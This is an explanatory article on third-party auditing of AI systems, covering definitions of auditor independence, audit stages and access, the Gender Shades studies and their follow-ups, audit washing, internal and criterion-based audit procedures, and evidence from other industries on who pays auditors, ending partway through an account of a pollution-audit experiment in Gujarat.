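# Third-party auditing of AI systems and how the sector of use limits what an audit can show

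## What is a third-party audit of an AI system?

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of that system, or of the organisation behind it, by people who neither built it nor run it. They compare what the system does with what it ought to do, and report the result so that somebody can be held accountable for it. Companies have long been audited in other ways. Accountants check their books, and inspectors visit aircraft makers, food plants and nursing homes. Auditing AI is a newer practice, and people use the term loosely. It can cover both a consultancy's paid test of a vendor's hiring software and an investigation by journalists who test a criminal-risk score without asking the company that sells it.

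### The definition

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an assessment as an audit if it is independent, judges an identified target against stated expectations, and aims, explicitly or implicitly, at accountability.

Independence means that the people assessing the system are separate from the engineers who built it. Birhane and colleagues define it loosely enough that a separate team inside the same company qualifies. In a third-party audit, the auditor must come from outside both the developer and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system on people, such as an employer, a hospital or a bank.

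An audit must examine a specific system that can be named. Under this definition, researchers who train their own toy model and measure its fairness have not conducted an audit. Auditors can sometimes test a stand-in for the system, however. One audit of Proctorio, a commercial product for monitoring exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source software it uses. This is weaker evidence than a test of Proctorio itself, because the vendor may have changed OpenCV or added to it.

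The expectations for an AI system can come from a statute, a numerical threshold, a moral principle or the company's own advertising. The expectation the auditor chooses is the audit criterion, the rule used to decide whether the system passes or fails.

Definitions of an audit differ on whether it must include accountability. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the ISO/IEC international standard for the vocabulary of product checking, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, adopts Birhane and colleagues' definition, which also requires the audited organisation to face consequences or act on the outcome, however thorough the performance analysis. An accurate report that is filed away and has no effect would therefore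 complete an audit under the ISO/IEC definition but not under Birhane and colleagues'.

### Who counts as a third party

Audits are usually divided into three classes. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a public body checks a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, someone independent of both conducts the audit. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) still sorts audits this way, with certification and regulatory audits in the third class.

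Sources disagree about whether an outside firm paid by the developer counts as a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional view, on which it can. The paper's example is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook hired in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. The same view does not count investigations by journalists and academics as audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people working in the field, instead classes contractors as second parties and only auditors with no contract as third parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, and calls the hired ones "external".

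Birhane and colleagues' usage is the most likely to mislead, because they call any auditor with a contract with the audited company "internal", even if it is a separate firm. Their definition makes the auditors that large online platforms must hire under the European Union's Digital Services Act "internal", although the law calls them "independent".

| Source | A consultancy that the developer hires | A journalist or academic with no contract |
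|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues, on convention | Third-party | Not conventionally an auditor |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Second-party | Third-party |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External | Third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | External |

Even standards bodies' definitions differ slightly. ISO/IEC classifies work by a consultant under the company's control as first-party, even if the consultant is not an employee. It also counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users, whereas ISO's auditing guidelines list regulatory audits as third-party.

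This has led to disputes. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, worked under contract for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. They examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. As *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts, pymetrics then marketed the study as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded it and that several pymetrics employees were co-authors. The funding alone doesn't settle much, since by convention a third party can be paid. The employees' co-authorship is much harder to reconcile with any of these definitions.

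A third-party auditor of an AI system is an outsider who neither built the system nor runs it. Commissioned auditors work under a contract with the auditee (the organisation under examination), which usually chooses and pays them. Uncommissioned auditors have no such contract. For example, ProPublica journalists were uncommissioned when they analysed a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. They found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Uncommissioned auditors choose what to investigate but often struggle to get information, while commissioned auditors may see much more but have less say over what is made public. Regulators fit this division a little awkwardly, because they also have no contract but may have legal powers that journalists lack.

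### The four stages of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide auditing into finding the harm, setting the standard, measuring, and communicating the result. In an invented example, a software firm sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants.

Somebody first has to know that the tool exists. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) puts this step at the start of an audit because it is not always clear that there is an AI system to examine, and an applicant who gets a rejection email may not know that software ranked her. The auditor may learn of the tool through complaints or by searching for it. Either way, the auditor has to choose a target, a group of people and a suspected harm. Here the suspected harm is that women reach the interview less often than men.

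An audit also needs a standard specific enough that a system can fail it. "The tool should be fair" is too vague. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring, is far more exact. It divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio, and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the employer interviews the 264 highest-ranked applicants, of whom 180 are men and 84 are women. The auditor calculates selection rates of 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, and the tool fails. If the employer instead interviews the top 564 applicants, of whom 360 are men and 204 are women, the rates are 60% and 51%, the ratio is 0.85, and the tool passes, although the ranking is the same. A ranking tool does not select anybody until someone sets a cutoff, so an auditor who sets it after seeing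 the data can more or less choose the verdict. This is why the ISO/IEC definition includes a note that the requirements must exist before the audit begins. Neither ratio measures whether the top-ranked applicants would be good at the job, which is a different criterion and needs different data.

Last, the auditor reports the findings to someone, such as the software firm, its customers, a regulator or the press, and may also push for a remedy. *Can AI be Accountable?* treats this last activity, "audit advocacy", as the point at which sanctions enter the process.

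Not every audit goes through all four stages. A commissioned auditor often starts at the third, because a contract or a law has already named the target and the standard. Most of the available tools also serve the middle stages. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) counts 390 tools, of which 184 help to identify or manage standards and 116 help to analyse performance. Only 43 help to discover harms, 13 support advocacy and 2 support communicating the results. The number of tools is a poor measure of effort, since some work, such as writing to a regulator, needs no special software, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the field has focused on the middle stages.

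### What auditors examine

Some audits examine data. One examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures for training image classifiers, and its creators later withdrew the collection. Other audits examine models, such as those the US tax authority uses to pick returns for inspection, or products in use, such as YouTube's comment moderation. Birhane and colleagues also describe "ecosystem" audits of the people and institutions around a system. In one, researchers held workshops with front-line child welfare workers and with families affected by the agencies' algorithms.

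An audit can also examine an organisation's procedures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the leading AI developers to review the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, partly because a model can do harm even when it is used only internally. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, lists audit questions at all these levels. They cover whether the system suits its actual use, whether the data are of adequate quality, and whether the organisation monitors the system and keeps proper records.

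For the applicant-ranking tool, the data might be an employer's past hiring decisions, and the model turns an application into a score. The product consists of the model, the employer's settings, and a recruiter who may or may not follow the ranking. Finding no problems in one of these does not show that the others have none. For example, the model could score men and women alike while recruiters skip the women it ranks highly.

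Auditors sometimes examine only a model but present the result as an audit of the whole system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model. Even among these, they found a study that claimed to audit melanoma classification systems but measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model catches). They also cite an earlier count that found over 57% of measures for responsible AI addressed the model and 3% addressed the full system. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

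### Testing, certification and conformity assessment

Developers routinely test their own systems, and they usually know far more about them than any outsider. NTIA notes that self-assessment is currently more mature than independent assessment, and that independent assessments often start from it. It also notes that people may go easier on their own work. The developer of the ranking tool could calculate the same impact ratio as an outside auditor, but a reader would have to take the developer's word for which applicants and which cut-off went into it.

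Brundage and colleagues distinguish four related terms. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. A verification checks whether a specific claim is true. An assessment can involve either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment meant to give other people assurance.

Certification comes after such work. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's attestation that an object meets specified requirements. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. An audit can end in an unfavorable report, but a certificate is issued only if the object is found to meet the requirements. Accreditation attests that the certifying body is competent and impartial.

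A conformity assessment is any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, which in regulation means legal ones. The maker can sometimes do it alone, so a buyer can't assume that a product with a conformity assessment has been independently audited.

The label "audit" is not a reliable indication of which of these things happened. According to Davis and colleagues, aerospace certification requires an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from tests at the same level as the requirement. Fewer than half of their 58 documents on AI use the word "auditor", and in 46.6% the system's developers take part in the audit.

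### Timing and access

An audit can take place before deployment, during a limited release while the design is still changing, or after the system is in wide use. Business for Social Responsibility reviewed Google's facial recognition system for celebrities before its release, while ProPublica examined a score that courts were already using. An early audit can prevent harm, but the auditors have to guess how people will use the product. Once the system is in use, they can study real outcomes, though some of these will already have harmed people. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or users' behaviour changes.

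Audits also differ in what the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. For the ranking tool, that might mean submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Brundage and colleagues use "gray-box" for access in between, such as when the auditor can see some internal logs but not the weights.

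*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, so the boundary is not firm. How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor may be able to show that the tool marks down women's names by submitting invented applications, but will probably need to see the training data to find out whether the tool learned this from an employer's past decisions.

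## What are the arguments for and against outside auditors?

The usual argument for outside auditors is that developers, though they know their own systems best, have reasons not to look for certain faults and not to publish the ones they find. Evidence that a product works worse for one group can drive away customers and help people who sue the company, and a company that never measures the difference has nothing to disclose. NTIA notes that firms often keep their internal evaluations private. Forcing them to publish might not help much. A software trade group and an insurers' association both told the agency that firms examine themselves less thoroughly when they must disclose the results. They were arguing against compulsory disclosure, but their point also supports having outsiders do the examining.

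Buyers can't easily get information that developers leave out. In 2017, for their paper *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru read the documentation for three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. None of the vendors reported accuracy on existing tests or described the training data, and one disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use. The people in the photographs know even less. A woman whom the software labels as a man sees only that one mistake, and she can't tell whether it happens more often to women who look like her unless someone collects many cases.

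Supporters also argue that publishing the findings makes companies act. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, credit outside audits with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and recalls or redesigns of the systems. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, points to medicines and car safety, where audits have helped identify safe products and get defective ones off the market. These examples show that audits can have these effects, but not how often they do or whether the companies would have changed anyway. *Gender Shades* is more useful on those questions because researchers measured the products again after publication.

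### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist rated each face on a six-point skin-type scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter half and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They had only the black-box access that any customer has.

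The products classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly, which a vendor might have thought good enough to advertise, but most of the errors were on darker-skinned women. Their error rate ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, while the rate for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. Poor photographs from some parliaments could have explained this difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. They found the same pattern, and every face that Microsoft's product misclassified in that subset belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

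"Gender Shades" borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a vendor about a flaw before they publish it. The three companies received the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and the public version named them in February 2018. Naming three competitors at once gave each a reason to worry about being the last to improve.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on systems from the three companies named in the first audit and from two it had left out, Amazon and Kairos. The original three companies had all released new versions of their systems by then.

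| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error rate for all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

This is good evidence that the audit changed the products, though not proof. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. There are also only five companies, and the researchers did not pick Amazon and Kairos at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which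 makes a coincidence unlikely. The companies also had no copy of the test photographs, so they could not have trained on them.

IBM's retest also supports the case for outside auditors. IBM replicated the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the faces on which its software was at least 99% confident. Using that threshold may be sensible in practice, but a customer who saw only IBM's figure would have had a very different idea of how the software performs on the other faces.

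### What later tests found

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. For gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.50 at Amazon and 19.10 at Clarifai, which no public audit had previously covered. Amazon had done worst of all in 2018, but since then *Actionable Auditing* had named it and it had released a new version. The photographs differed from the earlier ones, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Amazon's improvement after it was named makes it more convincing that naming companies leads them to improve.

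The same test also showed that the improvement was narrow. When the software estimated age instead of gender, the gap was 29.47 points at Microsoft and 29.10 at Amazon, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Some of that gap may arise because age is harder to judge from a photograph, and both products did badly on it overall. Still, Raji and colleagues suspect that companies fix only the task an auditor has publicly tested, as a company might if it wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

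Tests of face recognition proper, which matches one photograph to another, also show demographic gaps in accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that they wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reports that every system in its more recent test still produced worse results for women from the Global South. Public audits seem to have fixed particular products on a particular task, while the rest of the industry changed little.

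### Audit washing

Critics worry most about false assurance. They use the term "audit washing" for using an audit to make a system look trustworthy when the auditor has not tested the parts that matter. The standard example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. It hired an outside firm, ORCAA, to audit one of its products, and the audit found no bias. According to *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024), HireVue had not let the auditors examine its most controversial features, including the analysis of candidates' faces. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings. HireVue later dropped facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced changes only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

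An inadequate audit can be worse than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* warns that it can hide a system's faults and lend the system credibility. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes how officials then cite the completed audit as proof of due diligence, leaving people who still object with little to appeal to.

Honest audits carry some of the same risk. Several American bills on face recognition, or their accompanying memos, proposed requiring results from *Gender Shades* and NIST's tests before accrediting products. Buolamwini and Gebru, who co-wrote *Saving Face*, opposed this. They and their co-authors called their own statistical test a "low bar not to be caught tripping over". A product that passes it may still do badly at age estimation or at the task the police buy it for.

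The best reply is that the problem is hiding what an audit covered. NTIA considers it critical that auditors disclose what they examined and how. If HireVue's customers had known that the audit left out facial analysis, they could hardly have taken it as approval of that feature. Companies also praised their own products before anyone audited them, so banning weak audits would not end the praise. But disclosure only helps people who read past the headline, and an auditor who depends on the client for the next contract has little incentive to make the gaps prominent.

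### Turning justice into a statistic

Some critics accept the auditors' numbers but think the auditors are asking the wrong question. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. A statistician can check whether the coin is fair and, with more effort, whether the person tossing it is cheating, but no number of tosses will show whether a coin toss is a fair way to make the decision.

None of the companies disputed the findings of *Gender Shades*, and IBM and Microsoft promised to do better. For people who wanted the police to stop using face recognition, this was a mixed result. Police tend to use such systems in minority neighbourhoods, and one that recognises Black faces more reliably could make surveillance there more effective. *Saving Face* raises a similar problem with classifying gender at all. Software that sorts every face into male or female can harm transgender and non-binary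 people whether or not its label counts as correct, so a company that closes the accuracy gap may have improved a product it should not sell. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, argues more broadly that audits treat bias as a flaw to remove from an algorithm, which draws attention away from structural remedies and may entrench the industry's power.

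This is a fair description of many audits, but the campaigners also needed the numbers. Shareholders and civil rights groups cited *Gender Shades* when they asked companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020, during the protests over racism in American policing, IBM left the market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended police sales. The protests were probably the main reason, but the audit had given critics specific figures to quote.

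A statistic can also expose a bad design decision. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a study of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much a patient would cost instead of how ill the patient was, and the researchers discovered this mattered by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. This ordinary statistical comparison led directly to the question of what the software should predict. However, Birhane and colleagues name the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power as harms that audits cannot capture, and they think these harms require moral or rights-based arguments instead.

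### Cost and missing standards

Audits take a lot of work, and the results may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier tests of the app's recommendations with automated accounts. The original teams had published incomplete code, so the researchers had to reconstruct the missing parts. They also had to give the accounts new instructions, because the app was no longer likely to recommend videos about an event from years before, and TikTok changed the code of its pages several times while they worked. Even audits that start a few days apart can produce different results because different videos have become popular, so auditors who want current results have to keep running new audits.

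AI Now complains that this burden falls on the people with the fewest resources. Audits can also lead to harm for people who never agreed to take part. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr. The licences allowed public use, but neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had consented to a face recognition dataset.

A law can make companies pay for audits, as the European Union does with yearly audits of large platforms, but the auditor then works for the company it is auditing. An audit can also be inexpensive. *Gender Shades* needed 1,270 public portraits, a dermatologist and ordinary customer accounts, and three companies rebuilt their products afterward. Few regulatory interventions are that cheap, although an audit that needs a company's internal records will be much harder to do on a small budget.

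The lack of agreed standards is harder to fix. Groves finds no standard test for bias across settings, and no professional body or certification scheme for testers. As a result, two competent auditors can examine similar systems and report results that readers cannot compare. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audit reports on large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, found significant inconsistencies in approach and outcome, even though the auditors all worked from the same law.

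The obvious reply is that standards can be written, and that early audits help people learn what to put in them. New York's law on hiring software, despite its failures, produced a standard test. But standards also have drawbacks. One organisation told NTIA that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, audits should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would make reports comparable, but it would also push auditors towards whatever is easiest to answer that way. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) predicts something similar in Europe and Britain. It warns that traditional audit firms, with their templates and tight timelines, may crowd out the more inventive methods that researchers have developed. Academics and journalists are not well placed to keep those methods going, because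 they tend to move on to the next project.

### Why only some audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out what audits achieve. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly conference papers, some of which discuss auditing as a practice instead of testing a system. They also examined six kinds of practice outside universities: journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies, and reports that companies publish with outside help. They defined impact as any documented change that followed directly from an audit, such as a revised algorithm, a new policy or a fine. They applied this definition generously, even counting press coverage of a harm that people had overlooked.

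By that measure, the academic work often had no clear effect, though *Gender Shades* was an exception. Academics usually published their results and rarely demanded that anyone act on them. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and 14% mentioned "accountability".

Audits by journalists had the most visible effects. Birhane and colleagues credit ProPublica and The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, with helping to bring about a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. They also credit such reporting with ending the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won a court order in Idaho that stopped an algorithm from cutting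 the benefits of people with developmental disabilities. The effects of audits by consultancies and commercial law firms were mostly unclear, partly because these firms keep the work confidential.

These comparisons need some caution because the survey does not calculate a success rate for any group, and an audit that quietly persuaded a company to fix something would not appear in it. The gap between journalists and academics is probably real, but it may be smaller than it appears in the survey. The researchers looked at two of the most prominent journalism outlets, which presumably have more successes than most, but left out general academic journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some of the most influential studies appear.

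Birhane and colleagues argue that the choice of target and the demands attached to an audit matter more than the technical details of the test. An audit that names a company, describes a specific harm and asks for a specific remedy is harder to ignore. ORCAA's report on HireVue, by contrast, drew criticism for being too general to support any particular demand. It also helps if the auditors work with people the system has harmed, or have legal powers behind them. Birhane and colleagues add that the type of auditor is not a primary factor. Their own evidence makes this hard to accept entirely, because uncommissioned auditors are freer to choose their targets and demands.

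Two British cases show how much the fate of an algorithm can depend on events outside an audit. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide most university places. The Home Office, the interior ministry, was using another algorithm to sort visa applications. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, challenged both. It sued the Home Office over the visa algorithm, which it called racist, and the ministry agreed in August to abandon it. The government dropped the calculated grades the same month.

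Birhane and colleagues credit Foxglove's work with both withdrawals, although the students who protested in the streets share the credit for the one involving grades. In such cases Foxglove relies more on legal analysis, interviews and other people's research than on its own tests. Ofqual's algorithm already had technical documents, which Terzis and colleagues describe as closer to the ad hoc quality checks that British government analysts have done for decades than to an audit against a set standard. These documents did not prevent the outcry. The algorithms were withdrawn because people with a claim against the government pressed that claim in court or in public. A private company that faces neither a lawsuit nor bad publicity can ignore a critical audit, as Groves also points out.

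*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds two cases in which the organisation cooperated. After users noticed that Twitter's software for cropping pictures tended to cut out Black faces, the company published the code, offered prizes to outsiders who found more biases, and stopped using the software for most image previews. In the Netherlands, the agency that pays student grants used a set of rules to decide which students to check for fraud. Although the rules were far simpler than a modern AI model, they stayed in use from 2012 to 2023. Outside auditors who had access to the agency's data showed that the rules discriminated, and the affected students obtained redress.

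## How should an audit be run, and who should choose and pay the auditor?

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out a step-by-step procedure for auditing an AI system before its launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, and the procedure is written for companies that want to audit their own products. An outside auditor can follow much of it, but some steps require powers that only insiders have.

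### A procedure for insiders

The procedure goes by the name SMACTR, after the initials of its five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds the system and how, and start listing ways it could fail | Map of the people involved; map of the development process; report on interviews with staff |
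| Artifact collection | Gather the records that the developers should have kept | Checklist of records; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to do | Final failure analysis; plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

Several of these documents come from older industries. The failure analysis (in full, "failure modes and effects analysis") is a standard tool in aerospace. Engineers list the ways a design could go wrong and use the list to decide what to test first. The design history file comes from medical devices, whose makers must document every stage of development. Model cards and datasheets are newer. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, and a datasheet describes what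 a dataset contains and how its creators collected it.

Raji and colleagues follow two invented client projects through the stages of an audit: a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and software that screens for child abuse. At the scoping stage the booth looks harmless, since the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. During mapping, the auditors realise that it may not work for people who smile differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures where it is customary not to smile in formal photographs. The datasheet then shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger. For the child abuse software, the auditors note that a false alarm could break up a family and that a missed case could end in a child's death.

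The auditors test the system with inputs designed to make it fail. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, taking its likelihood from the tests and its severity from the earlier stages. The booth can go ahead if the developers add more varied training photographs and a screen that asks customers for permission. The company may delay or cancel the child abuse software.

The procedure has no pass mark. Raji and colleagues expect auditors to judge a system against the company's own AI principles, but the principles seldom specify, for example, how close two groups' error rates must be before the product can launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they do not propose any. Two audit teams could therefore complete every document and still disagree about whether the product should launch.

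Insiders can stop a bad product before it reaches anyone. *Who Audits the Auditors?* mentions that Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case became public in 2018. But employers can overrule insiders. Raji and colleagues recount in *Outsider Oversight* that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Timnit Gebru, who had helped write *Gender Shades* and the SMACTR procedure, was among those who left.

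### What changes for an outsider

Under SMACTR, the auditors can sometimes make a product team write a missing datasheet, or write it themselves. A commissioned auditor can ask for one and report that it doesn't exist, but the contract determines whether anyone has to provide it. An uncommissioned auditor usually can't see internal records, so they have to scope the audit from public sources and test the system with whatever access customers have, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

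The mapping stage is also harder for outsiders because they need someone to tell them whom to interview. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose auditors missed several major violations. The study attributed this partly to managers screening the information and interviews beforehand. An outside auditor of an AI system would face the same risk if the company's lawyers chose which engineers the auditor could interview.

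At the last stage, internal auditors and engineers jointly write the plan for fixing problems. This makes sense for colleagues, but an outside auditor who helps design the fix will be checking their own work at the next audit. For a similar reason, independence rules bar financial auditors from helping to prepare the accounts they audit. An outside auditor of AI can safely describe the fault and say what evidence would show that the company has fixed it, but should leave the redesign to the company.

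An external auditor also has no reason to accept the company's principles as the standard, and usually writes for readers who can't ask in person what a rating means. Still, Raji and colleagues intended the internal documents partly as material for later external audits, and an external auditor who receives a complete design history file can start by checking it instead of reconstructing how the company built the system.

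### Judging against fixed criteria

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for audits by outsiders, modelled on the auditing of company accounts. All six authors work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they have a commercial interest in the method, though they are unusually frank about its weaknesses.

In a "criterion audit", the auditor starts with a public list of conditions, each specific enough that evidence can show whether the system meets it. The system complies only if it meets them all. After learning how the system works, the auditor reviews documents the company submits and forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is genuine, for example by watching employees repeat a calculation or by looking through official messages. Finally, the auditor publishes a report with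 a verdict on each condition, and the system receives a certification that states the overall result.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 audit criteria for New York City's law on hiring software. Eight cover the statistics on disparate impact, which are the only part the law explicitly demands. Three cover whether somebody at the company is responsible for the risk of bias, and three cover whether the company has properly assessed that risk. They added these six because the statistics can mislead without them. For example, a recruiter might see candidates one page at a time and mostly call those on the first page. An auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of scores would probably never find this out, but one who learns it from the risk assessment can check whether the impact ratio takes it into account.

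In this version of the audit, the company runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. Lam and colleagues argue that this is more efficient, because some organisations use hundreds of algorithms, and that auditors who run their own tests may lack the distance to judge them impartially. The second argument is weak because another auditor could review the first one's tests, and the company would then have no control over the data or the settings. That control matters, as IBM's choice of a confidence threshold in its own *Gender Shades* retest showed. An auditor using Lam and colleagues' criteria might well have caught the problem, because the criteria require companies to justify such choices, but only by checking more than the arithmetic.

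With fixed criteria, people can compare results across systems, and companies know beforehand what they have to show. But an audit may miss harms that nobody thought to list. SMACTR's auditors noticed that the photo booth might not work for autistic customers because they had asked an open question about whom it could exclude. Calculating impact ratios by race and sex would not have led them to this problem. The two procedures therefore work best together, with insiders looking broadly for possible harms and an outsider checking their evidence against a public standard.

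Readers also need to know what a verdict means. Financial auditors choose from four defined types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor explains why they can't reach an opinion on the accounts. Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act end in "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted set of verdicts for AI audits in general, so a "pass" from one firm may mean less than a "pass" from another.

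They also admit that little stops an auditor from making the audit easy. A company can engage in "opinion shopping", which means looking for the auditor most likely to approve its system, and a careful procedure helps little if the company can avoid the auditors who follow it. An audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may then lose business to one that doesn't.

### What other industries show about payment

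*Outsider Oversight* looks at how audits work in other fields, including company accounts, organic food, children's toys and nursing homes. In some, a public agency sends inspectors, and in others the company chooses and pays a private auditor. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be practically indistinguishable from a self-assessment if the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides what they can see, and if little happens after the audit.

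There is a good deal of evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor can affect the result. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to pick lenient ones. Emissions-testing garages that can sell the customer other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed the limits. The best-known case is Enron, the American energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a lucrative client.

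Familiarity has a similar effect. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. This may be a reason to change auditors often, though the evidence for compulsory rotation is mixed. In one study of financial audits, companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after the lead auditor changed, which suggests that new auditors find past errors. But auditors also get better at their work as they learn about a client, and a change of auditor loses that knowledge. In AI the loss could be large, since an auditor may need a long time just to understand how a big platform's data on housing advertisements fit together.

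Most of this evidence comes from comparing auditors who already worked under different arrangements and may also have differed in other ways. In one study of pollution audits, researchers avoided this problem by assigning the arrangements at random.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute had been required to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit,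 while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

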